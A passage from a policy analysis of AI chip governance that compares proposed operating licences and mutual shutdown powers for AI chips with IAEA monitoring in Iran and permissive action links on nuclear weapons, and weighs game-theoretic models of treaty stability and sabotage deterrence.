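In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring measures. It let the IAEA's equipment keep recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, for the agency to recover if Iran returned to the deal. On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that this equipment would also be removed, including 27 cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) records that the agency's own inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day. The agency thought it could still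 make sense of Iran's declarations if the cameras were reinstalled within three to four weeks.

Iran ended this monitoring without breaking a seal or deceiving a camera, so better protection against tampering would have made no difference. Under an AI treaty, a state could similarly tell its data centres to stop answering attestation challenges. Other states would know at once, which is useful warning, but they would not know what the chips did next. A gap of three to four weeks would also matter more, because in that time 1,000 H100s could perform about twice the computation that MIRI's draft allows for a training run.

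If chips kept sealed records during a dispute, inspectors might be able to fill the gap in monitoring later, as the IAEA's 2021 arrangement with Iran was meant to allow. But the host country would hold the records until then, and they could be lost. In June 2021, an incident at an Iranian centrifuge workshop damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data, and the agency could not fully reconstruct what the workshop had made.

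The ordinary inspections later broke down. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States did so on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. By November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the undamaged sites again. The United States and Israel launched further attacks in February 2026, and since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station.

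The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board in June, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attacks began. This stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency should check such material every month, but it can no longer say how much there is or where it is. It also does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant that Iran has declared.

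Iran says that it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. Whatever Iran's other motives, Coe and Vaynman describe this same fear that inspections will help an enemy choose its targets. A government that expected attacks on its data centres would have the same reason to keep their locations secret.

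The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning, Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In September, 23 members of the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the board found it in breach. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the council.

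## Comparison with permissive action links on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock, inside a nuclear weapon or attached to it, that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. It gives other states almost no information, unlike IAEA safeguards, which produce evidence but cannot stop anything. An operating licence for an AI chip is similar to a permissive action link in that the person at the controls needs somebody else's permission. But a nuclear weapon's owner holds the code, and no state is known to have given its codes to an adversary.

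### Why the United States adopted the locks

By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, some of them on its allies' aircraft. American law barred it from giving those allies control of the weapons. The congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the country had already legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied planes, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints a briefing on declassified files.

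Officials also feared that somebody would fire a weapon without the President's approval. A State Department memo argued that a simple lock would reduce or remove the danger of an ally seizing and using a weapon, which American custody arrangements did not always guard against. The lock would do little, according to the memo, about American commanders who fired too soon. OpEdNews recounts that an official named Pender got the feeling from a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit".

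On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, compared five options. The narrowest covered only the missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that were on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which added the weapons of American forces, including those in Britain and on carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

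Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of increasing difficulty: stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to a foreign power or organised group that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but that protection after a seizure needed more research. If a lock on AI chips is meant to restrain the government that has the chips, its designers face that last problem from the start.

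The American armed forces disliked the locks, partly because a weapon would be useless if the code failed to arrive. Wiesner replied that commanders at any level could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who would then be as ready to fire as before. This was a sensible reply, but it meant that knowing a weapon had a lock told an observer little about who could use it. The lock restrained every officer in Europe if the code was kept in Washington, but mainly allies and thieves if it was kept in the local safe.

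Installing locks across the whole arsenal took far longer than Wiesner's two years for Europe. In 1974 the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no lock, and the Navy finished fitting its own only in the mid-1990s. The United States owned all of these weapons and could order the work at any time, advantages that an international programme for AI chips would not have.

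### Whether the locks ever served arms control

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. American locks could not prevent a rogue Soviet officer from starting a war, so the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had good locks too.

The United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and the Soviet Union developed a similar system. The two countries also signed an agreement in 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", but neither gained the right to check the other's.

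The locks served arms control if the term covers anything that makes war between rivals less likely, but they never verified a limit on weapons or reduced the number of weapons on either side. They needed little verification because a government has its own reasons to stop its officers from firing without orders, so the gain from cheating (G in Coe and Vaynman's terms) was small. The gain from cheating on a limit on AI training is unlikely to be small, since a state might benefit greatly from secretly training a more capable model.

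The United States also helped France indirectly in the early 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted what American scientists could pass on, so French scientists described their own work and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This was slower than handing over a finished device, but the French built their own locks and so had less reason to fear that an American had hidden something in them.

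### The debate over helping Pakistan

In the following decades, several writers argued for sharing the locks more widely. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) considers Dan Caldwell's and Gregory Giles's arguments the best. Caldwell published his proposal in the journal *Survival* in 1987, and Giles wrote in 1993 about countries with undeclared arsenals.

The main test was Pakistan, with which American officials debated sharing security techniques at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing them because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law. Others worried that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons,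 a concern that had already led the Clinton administration to refuse China in the early 1990s.

Pakistani officials worried that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn them off. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, and Lewis both take this from a November 2007 *New York Times* report that relied heavily on current and former American officials, so the evidence of what Pakistani officials believed is second-hand. Neither account offers evidence that anyone in Washington planned such a feature.

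The suspicion was still reasonable. To rule out a hidden switch, Pakistani engineers would have had to take the device apart and understand all of it, which would have revealed what the Americans wanted to keep secret. If the United States had supplied a sealed device, Pakistan would have had to trust American assurances that it contained no such switch. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for inspections.

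RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives another reason for the refusal. American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness once it had better control over launches, raising the overall risk. Nobody can test this because the transfer never happened.

The Bush administration helped in other ways. It spent almost $100 million over six years on a highly classified programme to secure Pakistan's weapons, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), which summarises the *New York Times* report. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, among other things, but Pakistan's reluctance to reveal critical details of its arsenal hampered even this effort. Pakistan is believed to have developed its own coded locks.

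Mistrust later made Pakistan's weapons harder to guard. In May 2011, American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government beforehand. Deccan Herald's *Pakistan's nuclear weapons vulnerable to theft*, citing a joint report by two American magazines that used unnamed sources, says the raid reinforced Pakistan's old fear that Washington might try to dismantle its arsenal. To hide the weapons from the Americans, the general in charge of them reportedly dispersed their parts to more places and moved them without armoured, well-defended convoys. Pakistan feared a raid rather than a switch, but a government that suspected a foreign switch in its AI chips might also hide them, which would make an inspector's work harder.

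### Keys, threats and the cost of failure

The table compares the nuclear lock with two uses of an operating licence on AI chips.

| | Permissive action link | Licence from the chip owner's own government | Licence from a rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The state that owns the weapon | The government with power over the owner | A foreign government |
| Whom it restrains | Allied hosts, disobedient officers, thieves | Companies, smugglers, thieves | The chip owner and its government |
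| What a rival can confirm | Very little | Very little without inspection | That it refused a licence, but not that the chip stopped |
| Cost if it wrongly stays locked | The weapon fails when its owner needs it | Lawful work stops | Lawful work stops, perhaps because the rival wanted it to |
| Cost if it wrongly opens | Somebody may use the weapon without authority | A company may break the rules | A state may break the agreement |

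American nuclear weapons in Europe partly blur the distinction between an owner and an outsider. An Italian or Turkish crew could not use an American warhead without an American code, so for the crew, a foreign government held the key. But the United States owned the warhead, and the host country was an ally that had accepted those terms. The arrangement would be different if a state bought chips and the seller kept a key to them, because the buyer would own the chips.

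A permissive action link is also hard for a rival to check. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that the proper codes would not be available in an emergency. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Americans still disagree about whether the locks on their own missiles had meaningful codes, so a Soviet analyst at the time could hardly have known.

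An outsider would need to know that such a lock existed, that it worked, and that only the right people had the codes. For an AI chip, attestation might provide evidence of the first two, but it would not reveal whether an official had given the signing key to the company that was supposed to ask for permission.

The comparison is weakest on the consequences of failure. Nuclear planners follow what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always work when the President orders its use and never work without that order. The two demands conflict, since a stricter lock makes an unauthorised explosion less likely but a failure in wartime more likely. The United States would suffer from either failure, so it has reason to weigh both risks carefully.

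If a rival controls the switch, a mistaken stop hurts the chips' owner, while a failed stop hurts the rival. The rival would therefore want short licences and the owner would want long ones. Each would have good reason to doubt the other's technical advice about which licence length was safer.

### A lock before use and a switch during use

A permissive action link blocks a weapon until somebody authorises its use, and has no effect after that. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on the period before the President authorises an attack, and the danger of unauthorised launches grows after a first limited strike.

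Stopping an attack already under way takes a separate mechanism. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that in the late 1950s, American commanders could recall bombers at any point before they dropped their bombs. If the Soviet Union had also been able to send the recall signal, the bombers would have been useless as a deterrent. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

An operating licence on a chip blocks the chip at start-up and can also halt a training run already under way. A crew would need the code for a nuclear weapon at most once, and probably never. The owner of a chip with a licence lasting several days would need permission dozens of times a year, and each renewal would give the key holder another chance to refuse or demand something in return.

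A lock also barely reduces a nuclear weapon's usefulness to its owner in peacetime. Even in storage, the weapon can deter attacks for decades, as long as enemies believe that its owner could unlock it. An AI chip, by contrast, is useful only while it runs. This is one reason why the success of locks on nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945, is weak evidence of how states would tolerate locks on chips they use every hour.

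### What rivals can gain from each other's controls

RAND draws an encouraging lesson from the locks, which is that the United States made itself safer by helping the Soviet Union control its nuclear weapons and might want China to have safer AI for the same reason. An accident with a Chinese military system could start a crisis that harmed Americans, whoever was at fault. RAND also notes that American and Soviet experts had already been in contact before the sharing began, while a lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends that American and Chinese AI specialists hold talks now, even with modest aims.

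Under this approach to override channels, each state would build reliable off-switches for its own models and weapons, keep the keys, and tell the other in general terms how it had organised them. Neither would need to trust foreign hardware. The AI summits' promises of human control over nuclear decisions would also fit this approach, since a state can keep such a promise on its own and benefits if its rival keeps it too.

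RAND is cautious about sharing the technology itself, because much of it can also make AI more capable. For example, a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train a model to carry them out. The fear about Pakistan's readiness also applies here, because an army with a dependable off-switch for its autonomous weapons might use more of them, and sooner. RAND thinks it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting, on which China has practical experience, but accepts that even these talks could have some of the same effect.

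The history of permissive action links does not support giving a rival control of an AI override channel. The locks spread because each government could adopt them without depending on an enemy, and the Pakistani case suggests that even a rumour of outside control can undermine an offer of help. Chinese officials have voiced a similar suspicion about American AI chips. A chip that needed approval from several states would avoid giving one rival sole control, but no permissive action link is known to have worked that way between adversaries.

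One historical case comes close to a lock whose key a rival holds, though it arose by accident. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, while Moscow kept control of the codes and the command system. According to Blair (1992), Ukraine was tempted to keep the weapons for prestige, bargaining power and the money their uranium might bring, and as a counterweight to Russia. Ukraine and Kazakhstan bargained with Russia over their role in governing the forces, and many Western observers assumed that several new nuclear states would emerge.

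Ukraine instead agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up. The locks probably helped, because missiles that Ukraine could not fire were worth less to it, and because the locks made it harder for anyone to use the weapons during the talks. But Ukraine also received security assurances and compensation, so it is difficult to say how much the locks contributed. Ukraine had never chosen to let Moscow hold the codes, and the arrangement ended when the weapons were removed. A state that accepted a rival's switch on its AI chips would be agreeing to keep the switch for as long as it wanted to use the chips.

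## Mutual shutdown powers as a commitment device

Under a mutual shutdown agreement, each of two rivals could stop many of the other's AI chips. This would be more equal than the arrangement for the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, when Moscow held the codes and Ukraine had no matching power over Russia's weapons. The chips would run only on operating licences signed by both governments, and either government could stop them by not signing the next one. Aarne and Petrie call this a mutual veto. They do not expect states to use it regularly, but think it would give a state that was falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

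Mutual shutdown powers would work as a commitment device only if five conditions were met. Each side must fear that the other might break out, meaning abandon the agreement and race for a decisive lead. Losing its chips must hurt a state enough to deter it from breaking out. The switch must work on chips that the other side possesses. Using the switch first must not benefit either side, and using it must not itself start a conflict. No states are known to have tried such an arrangement, so the evidence comes from theory, analogy and what governments say about each other.

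### Fear of a breakout

Mutual suspicion is well documented. Asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats his answer as a typical case of the assurance dilemma, in which a state would accept a deal but doubts that its rival would keep it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, published the blunter view that China favours arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". Its comparisons with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union are evidence that Americans fear cheating, but weaker evidence that China plans it.

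Chinese analysts have their own reasons to worry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

Whether a breakout would succeed is much less certain. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive advantage may be technically impossible, since a state would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could widen very quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help.

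A government can fear a breakout even if it would fail, so this part of the argument is probably sound. But the same fear makes the agreement harder to sign, because a state that expects its rival to cheat will also expect it to misuse a shutdown switch.

### What losing the chips would cost

A government loses little by breaking a public promise if the prize is world dominance. Spending money to show good faith does not help much either, according to Patell and Guest, because an aggressive government would also spend it, to keep its rivals from attacking before it was ready. A penalty that depends on later behaviour, such as a shutdown that follows only from a breach, is more convincing.

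To deter cheating, a shutdown must also threaten a loss greater than what the cheater stands to gain. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a loss that seems huge today might seem trivial to a state that had already obtained much more powerful AI. That state might no longer need the chips its rival could shut down, or might be strong enough to ignore the consequences. A switch would therefore deter best early in a breakout, while the cheater still depended on licensed chips.

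Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote in a debate about sabotage, raise a related objection that a state that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose rival wrecks it. For licences, this means a shutdown limited to the forbidden training run would take away only what the cheater had already promised to give up. A penalty would have to stop some lawful work as well, which would make everyone more afraid of the switch.

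The United States and China would not lose equally from a shutdown. China does not make enough high-quality chips for its own needs, and its companies still use American designs, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The United States has more computing power to lose, but it could replace lost chips more easily. Equal shutdown powers might therefore threaten one country more than the other, and the balance would change as China's own chip industry grew.

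### Chips in the other side's hands

No one has yet built a lock that could resist a state that has the chip, and older chips would have no lock at all. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden chips also becomes unmanageable once a small facility is enough to violate an agreement. A state with enough hidden chips could continue even if its licensed ones were shut down.

A shutdown channel that one side has secretly disabled is worse for deterrence than no channel. The cheater knows that the other side can't carry out its shutdown threat, but the other side still relies on the channel and may have given up other protections in exchange for it.

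Patell and Guest describe a way to avoid depending on locks. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as security for a promise. It solves the problem of the owner having possession of the chips, but it works only if the chips abroad are a large share of what the owner needs, and the larger the share, the less likely the owner is to agree. A powerful owner might also try to recover the chips by force, although the host could destroy them first. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today that the United States would give up so much sovereignty, and far from obvious that it should.

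States could also leave the arrangement slowly by making new chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to give others time to react. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and they suggest that states could keep it that way.

### The temptation to go first

Nuclear deterrence depends partly on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the point as a threshold. A first strike is worth attempting only if the prize exceeds

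V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. With invented figures of 100 for D and 1 for I, the prize would have to exceed 910 to justify a strike if π were 0.1, but only about 12 if π were 0.9. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no comparable deterrent, because the loser could not retaliate.

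A mutual veto might supply one. A state needs only a signing key and an ordinary computer to refuse a licence, so it could still refuse to license its rival's AI chips after its own had stopped. π in the formula would therefore be low. But retaliation would be slow. If one side had just received three-month licences and the other's were about to expire, the first could refuse to renew the other's and be the only side with working chips for nearly three months.

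The temptation to disable other states' chips is much stronger for a state that has secretly found a way round its own locks. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could increase its advantage by refusing to sign for everyone else, which would disable their chips. Retaliation would have no effect on its own chips. Stealing the other side's key would create a similar imbalance.

A state losing an open race might also want to stop all the chips, including its own, because it would prefer a halt to defeat. Aarne and Petrie count this leverage as a benefit, since it could force the leading state to negotiate. The leading state might call it blackmail, particularly if the demands went beyond AI safety.

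### Whether a shutdown would start a conflict

Aarne and Petrie call the mutual veto a "less explosive" alternative to threatening to attack each other's data centres. Refusing a licence disables the chips without destroying them or directly killing anyone, and a new licence can restore them. If both states had agreed in a treaty on when either could refuse a licence, a refusal would also be harder to portray as aggression.

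A shutdown could still lead to violence if hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on the chips. Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely AI-based military effectively controls the country. A general whose systems stopped in a crisis would have to consider whether an invasion was coming. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. A foreign government that stopped the same infrastructure by refusing a licence could not safely assume the response would be milder.

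Accidents add to the danger, because a forgotten renewal looks the same as a sanction. Good communication would help, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Fear of escalation could also make the threat less believable, because a government might hesitate to stop its rival's chips for the same reason the rival dreads a shutdown. Patell and Guest discuss an automatic version, in which detecting a first strike would lock or destroy important American assets without a further decision. This would remove the doubt about whether anyone would dare to act, but a false alarm might be enough to cause the disaster.

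Of the five conditions, this one seems the hardest to meet for a switch that stops everything. Meeting it becomes more plausible if the switch affects only the chips used to develop new models. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating those chips from the ones that run finished models, especially in critical systems, and applying the veto only to development.

### Whose signature a licence needs

The number of signatures a licence requires determines who can stop the chips. If there are n key holders and a licence needs k of them to sign, n − k + 1 refusals will stop the chips. With three states holding one key each, any one of them can stop the chips if a licence needs all three signatures, any two can if it needs two, and all three must refuse if it needs only one.

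| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All three | One | Any one state can halt the chips, for a good reason or a bad one |
| Any two | Two | Two states can combine against the third |
| Any one | Three | Each state can always license its own chips |

Aarne and Petrie propose the last arrangement as a protection against abuse, because all the major states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. It could restrain a terrorist group, a company or a country without a key, but not the key holders, since each could sign its own licences. A commitment between the United States and China therefore requires licences that both must sign, and either could use these as a weapon by refusing to sign. With only two key holders, a licence can require one signature or both, so there is no compromise between the two arrangements.

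Changes to the rules inside the chips raise the same problem. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the "approvers", a few major states or blocs, must sign each new set of rules. This keeps any one of them from rewriting the rules for its own benefit, but also lets the approver least concerned about risk block a stricter rule. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, so that chip owners cannot avoid updates. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, every chip would lock.

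Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend the old rules in that case, so that one state could not hold the system hostage. But if a single signature were enough, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. They suggest that attestation could reveal which rules a chip was following, and that the devices holding the signing keys could number every signature to prevent conflicting approvals. They leave the details of the numbering to further research.

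Voting by supermajority would prevent deadlock, but a large enough group could then write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such devices, wants the list of signatories to be changeable, so that one government or a small group could start the system and admit others later without replacing the hardware. Dalrymple also wants the parties to be able to rule out certain future restrictions irreversibly, which would make a promise not to abuse the system more credible. He rejects any secret means of shutting down an owner's work. Aarne and Petrie like the idea of permanent limits on future rules but consider it technically difficult, because a program could not easily detect that a proposed rule was unfair to one country. They think allowing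 only changes that make the rules more permissive would be more feasible, though states could not then respond to a newly discovered danger.

### A guaranteed minimum of computing

The remaining protection against a hostile key holder is a baseline ruleset that would permit small jobs and approved models whatever happened to the licences. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The permitted clusters might be about as large as those criminals could build from consumer chips anyway, so the guarantee would add little danger.

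If the baseline allowed most work other than AI development, a deadlock over new rules would be inconvenient instead of catastrophic. States might not need a way to extend the old rules, and might accept majority voting more readily. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major power would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. They also think the baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

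The baseline of computing exempt from a shutdown would let a state keep its economy and armed forces running. The state would then have less reason to attack in response, but the threat of a shutdown would also deter it less. Negotiators would have to set the baseline low enough that losing the rest of its computing still mattered to a state, and there may be no such level for a state that expects a breakout to make it dominant.

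### A model of when cooperation holds

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when two states would keep an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If one side cheats, the other eventually notices and an unrestricted race begins. Cooperation holds if

W(1 − c)p < 1,

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The left side is what a cheater can expect to gain. The table shows how low p has to be.

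| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Cooperation holds if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Aarne and Petrie prefer the assumptions in the second row, under which a cheater would need odds of almost three to one. They think fast detection could keep a cheater from getting such odds. If detection were immediate, p would be close to 0.5, because neither side would have a head start. The last row therefore describes an agreement that equal rivals could not sustain even with perfect monitoring.

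The result depends heavily on W, which is near 1 for a state that cares mostly about keeping what it has and might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for one that values every gain in territory and resources equally. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise. With a 10% chance of catastrophe and p at 0.5, cooperation fails in the model once W exceeds about 2.2, so it holds for cautious governments but fails across most of the range for ambitious ones.

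The 10% figure is also a judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they expect an uncontrolled race to be riskier than AI development in general, and because they include disasters short of extinction, such as a great-power war. Leaders who thought the danger was close to zero would behave differently, even if researchers thought it was higher.

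The printed analysis gives the wrong condition for cooperation to be stable at any value of p. The printed condition is that c is greater than 1/W, but setting p to 1 in the inequality gives W(1 − c) < 1, so c must be greater than 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% instead of 67%, so cooperation is easier than the printed condition suggests. The two thresholds are equal when W is 2. When W is 4, the correct threshold is 75% instead of 25%, so many unstable agreements would meet the printed condition. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 result.

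Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several other limitations of their model. States would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, and giving defeat a value above 0 makes cheating more attractive. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit on p in their preferred case would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68. Aarne and Petrie also treat cheating as all or nothing, although a state might begin by refusing one inspection or quietly studying how to defeat the locks. They assume that a state with an overwhelming lead could not use it to make the race safer. They expect their main conclusions to hold if the model is refined in these ways.

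The same inequality can describe the decision to join an agreement. Under the preferred assumptions, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. A modest concession from the weaker side could make up the difference. The weaker side, with a 20% chance, would expect only 0.27 from a race, so it might use a veto to stop one.

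The model does not treat using an off-switch as a separate move. A reliable switch would lower p, because a cheater would lose its licensed chips once discovered, but a switch that stopped only the honest side's chips would raise p.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which the stock of computing power doubles every six months, so a cheater can reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. In the main example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. In month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

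These dates follow from values that Gan assumed for illustration. The mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers, and it suggests that p in Aarne and Petrie's model would rise during a long pause. Gan's model has no off-switch, and states respond to cheating by restarting their own development. Secure locks on all new chips could push the dates back, because the growing stock of chips would then be useless for a secret training run.

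### Verification or enforced rules

An agreement could use flexHEGs only to verify compliance, leaving each state physically able to break the rules. It could also have the chips enforce rules that no state could change alone. Aarne and Petrie judge that verification alone would probably be more stable, although enforcement looks like the stronger commitment.

Their reason is that successful cheating would bring a larger advantage under enforced rules than under verification. Under a verification agreement, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects the breach, so the cheater gains only a short lead. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly defeated the locks would be free of the limits while its honest rival's chips still obeyed them, and it could refuse to sign a change that would release those chips. If W is 1.5 and c is 0.1, a p of 0.55 under verification makes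 the expected gain from cheating 0.74, while a p of 0.85 under enforced rules makes it 1.15. With these values, only the verification agreement holds. Both values of p are invented, but p is higher under enforced rules because the honest side responds more slowly.

The argument is even stronger for a mutual veto, because the cheater could stop its rival's chips completely. It depends on the assumption that a single flaw could unlock many chips at once, which Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out.

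A state could not abandon enforced rules overnight after an election or a quarrel, and missing chips would still be unable to do forbidden work. By contrast, if a verification agreement collapsed, both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips that they could use in an extremely fast race. In the model, this danger raises c and so makes cheating less attractive, although it would be a grim reason for confidence in the agreement.

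The balance changes if a brief breach could be decisive. A state that needed only a few hours of forbidden computing to gain permanent dominance, or to cause a catastrophe, would not be deterred by its rival's ability to respond the next day, so only prevention would help. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour prevention for this reason, and add that nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to calculate a breakout time the way nuclear inspectors do.

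In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick victory particularly plausible. But their estimate of a few hours assumes almost continuous verification, which engineers have not yet demonstrated for large training clusters. The case for relying on verification depends on how quickly inspectors can detect a breach, because if they needed a month, a cheater would have a month to exploit it.

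### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States can threaten each other's AI projects without an agreement on chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert interference, escalate to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

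The threat of sabotage requires no new hardware and no consent from the target. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is already credible because leading AI projects depend on large, hot data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and because security at most laboratories is lax. Sabotage could also reach older chips without locks if the attacker knew where they were. An off-switch would take years to introduce and need the target's cooperation at the start, but it could in principle stop a chip at an unknown site.

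The greatest advantage of an off-switch over an attack is that a mistake is easier to correct. Critics of MAIM worry that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that clear warnings and graduated responses would reduce it. That may be so, but a government that wrongly withheld a licence could sign a new one the same day, whereas it could not undo an air strike.

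Some critics also doubt there would be time to act. David Abecassis argues that automated AI research could produce a decisive lead within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. A licence that expires after several days might stop a project in time even under the shorter estimate, but a three-month licence would not.

Threats of sabotage may also become more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cybersecurity could make covert sabotage and hacking ineffective. States could then threaten each other only with missile attacks, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

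The two approaches are compatible. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept verification. A state that agreed to a mutual veto would probably keep its ability to sabotage in case the locks failed.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Events since then have made the comparison less reassuring. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the IAEA lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on AI data centres could similarly end the inspections that any later agreement would depend on, and leave the attacker unsure how many chips had survived.

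## Cybersecurity and capture by an adversary

The main security objection to off-switches is that anyone who gained control of the override channel could stop every chip that the treaty body can. A state that took over its rival's channel could stop the rival's AI chips without bombing its data centres. The channel also becomes a more valuable target as the treaty covers more of the world's chips.

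The objection is even stronger for weapons. An enemy normally has to find and destroy drones a few at a time. If 5,000 drones obey the same stop signal, the enemy can try to obtain that signal years before a war and save it for the first day. The owner might not find out until then, because a captured channel works normally until the enemy uses it. An army that feared this would want to remove the channel before the fighting began, just when the other parties to the treaty would most want it to work.

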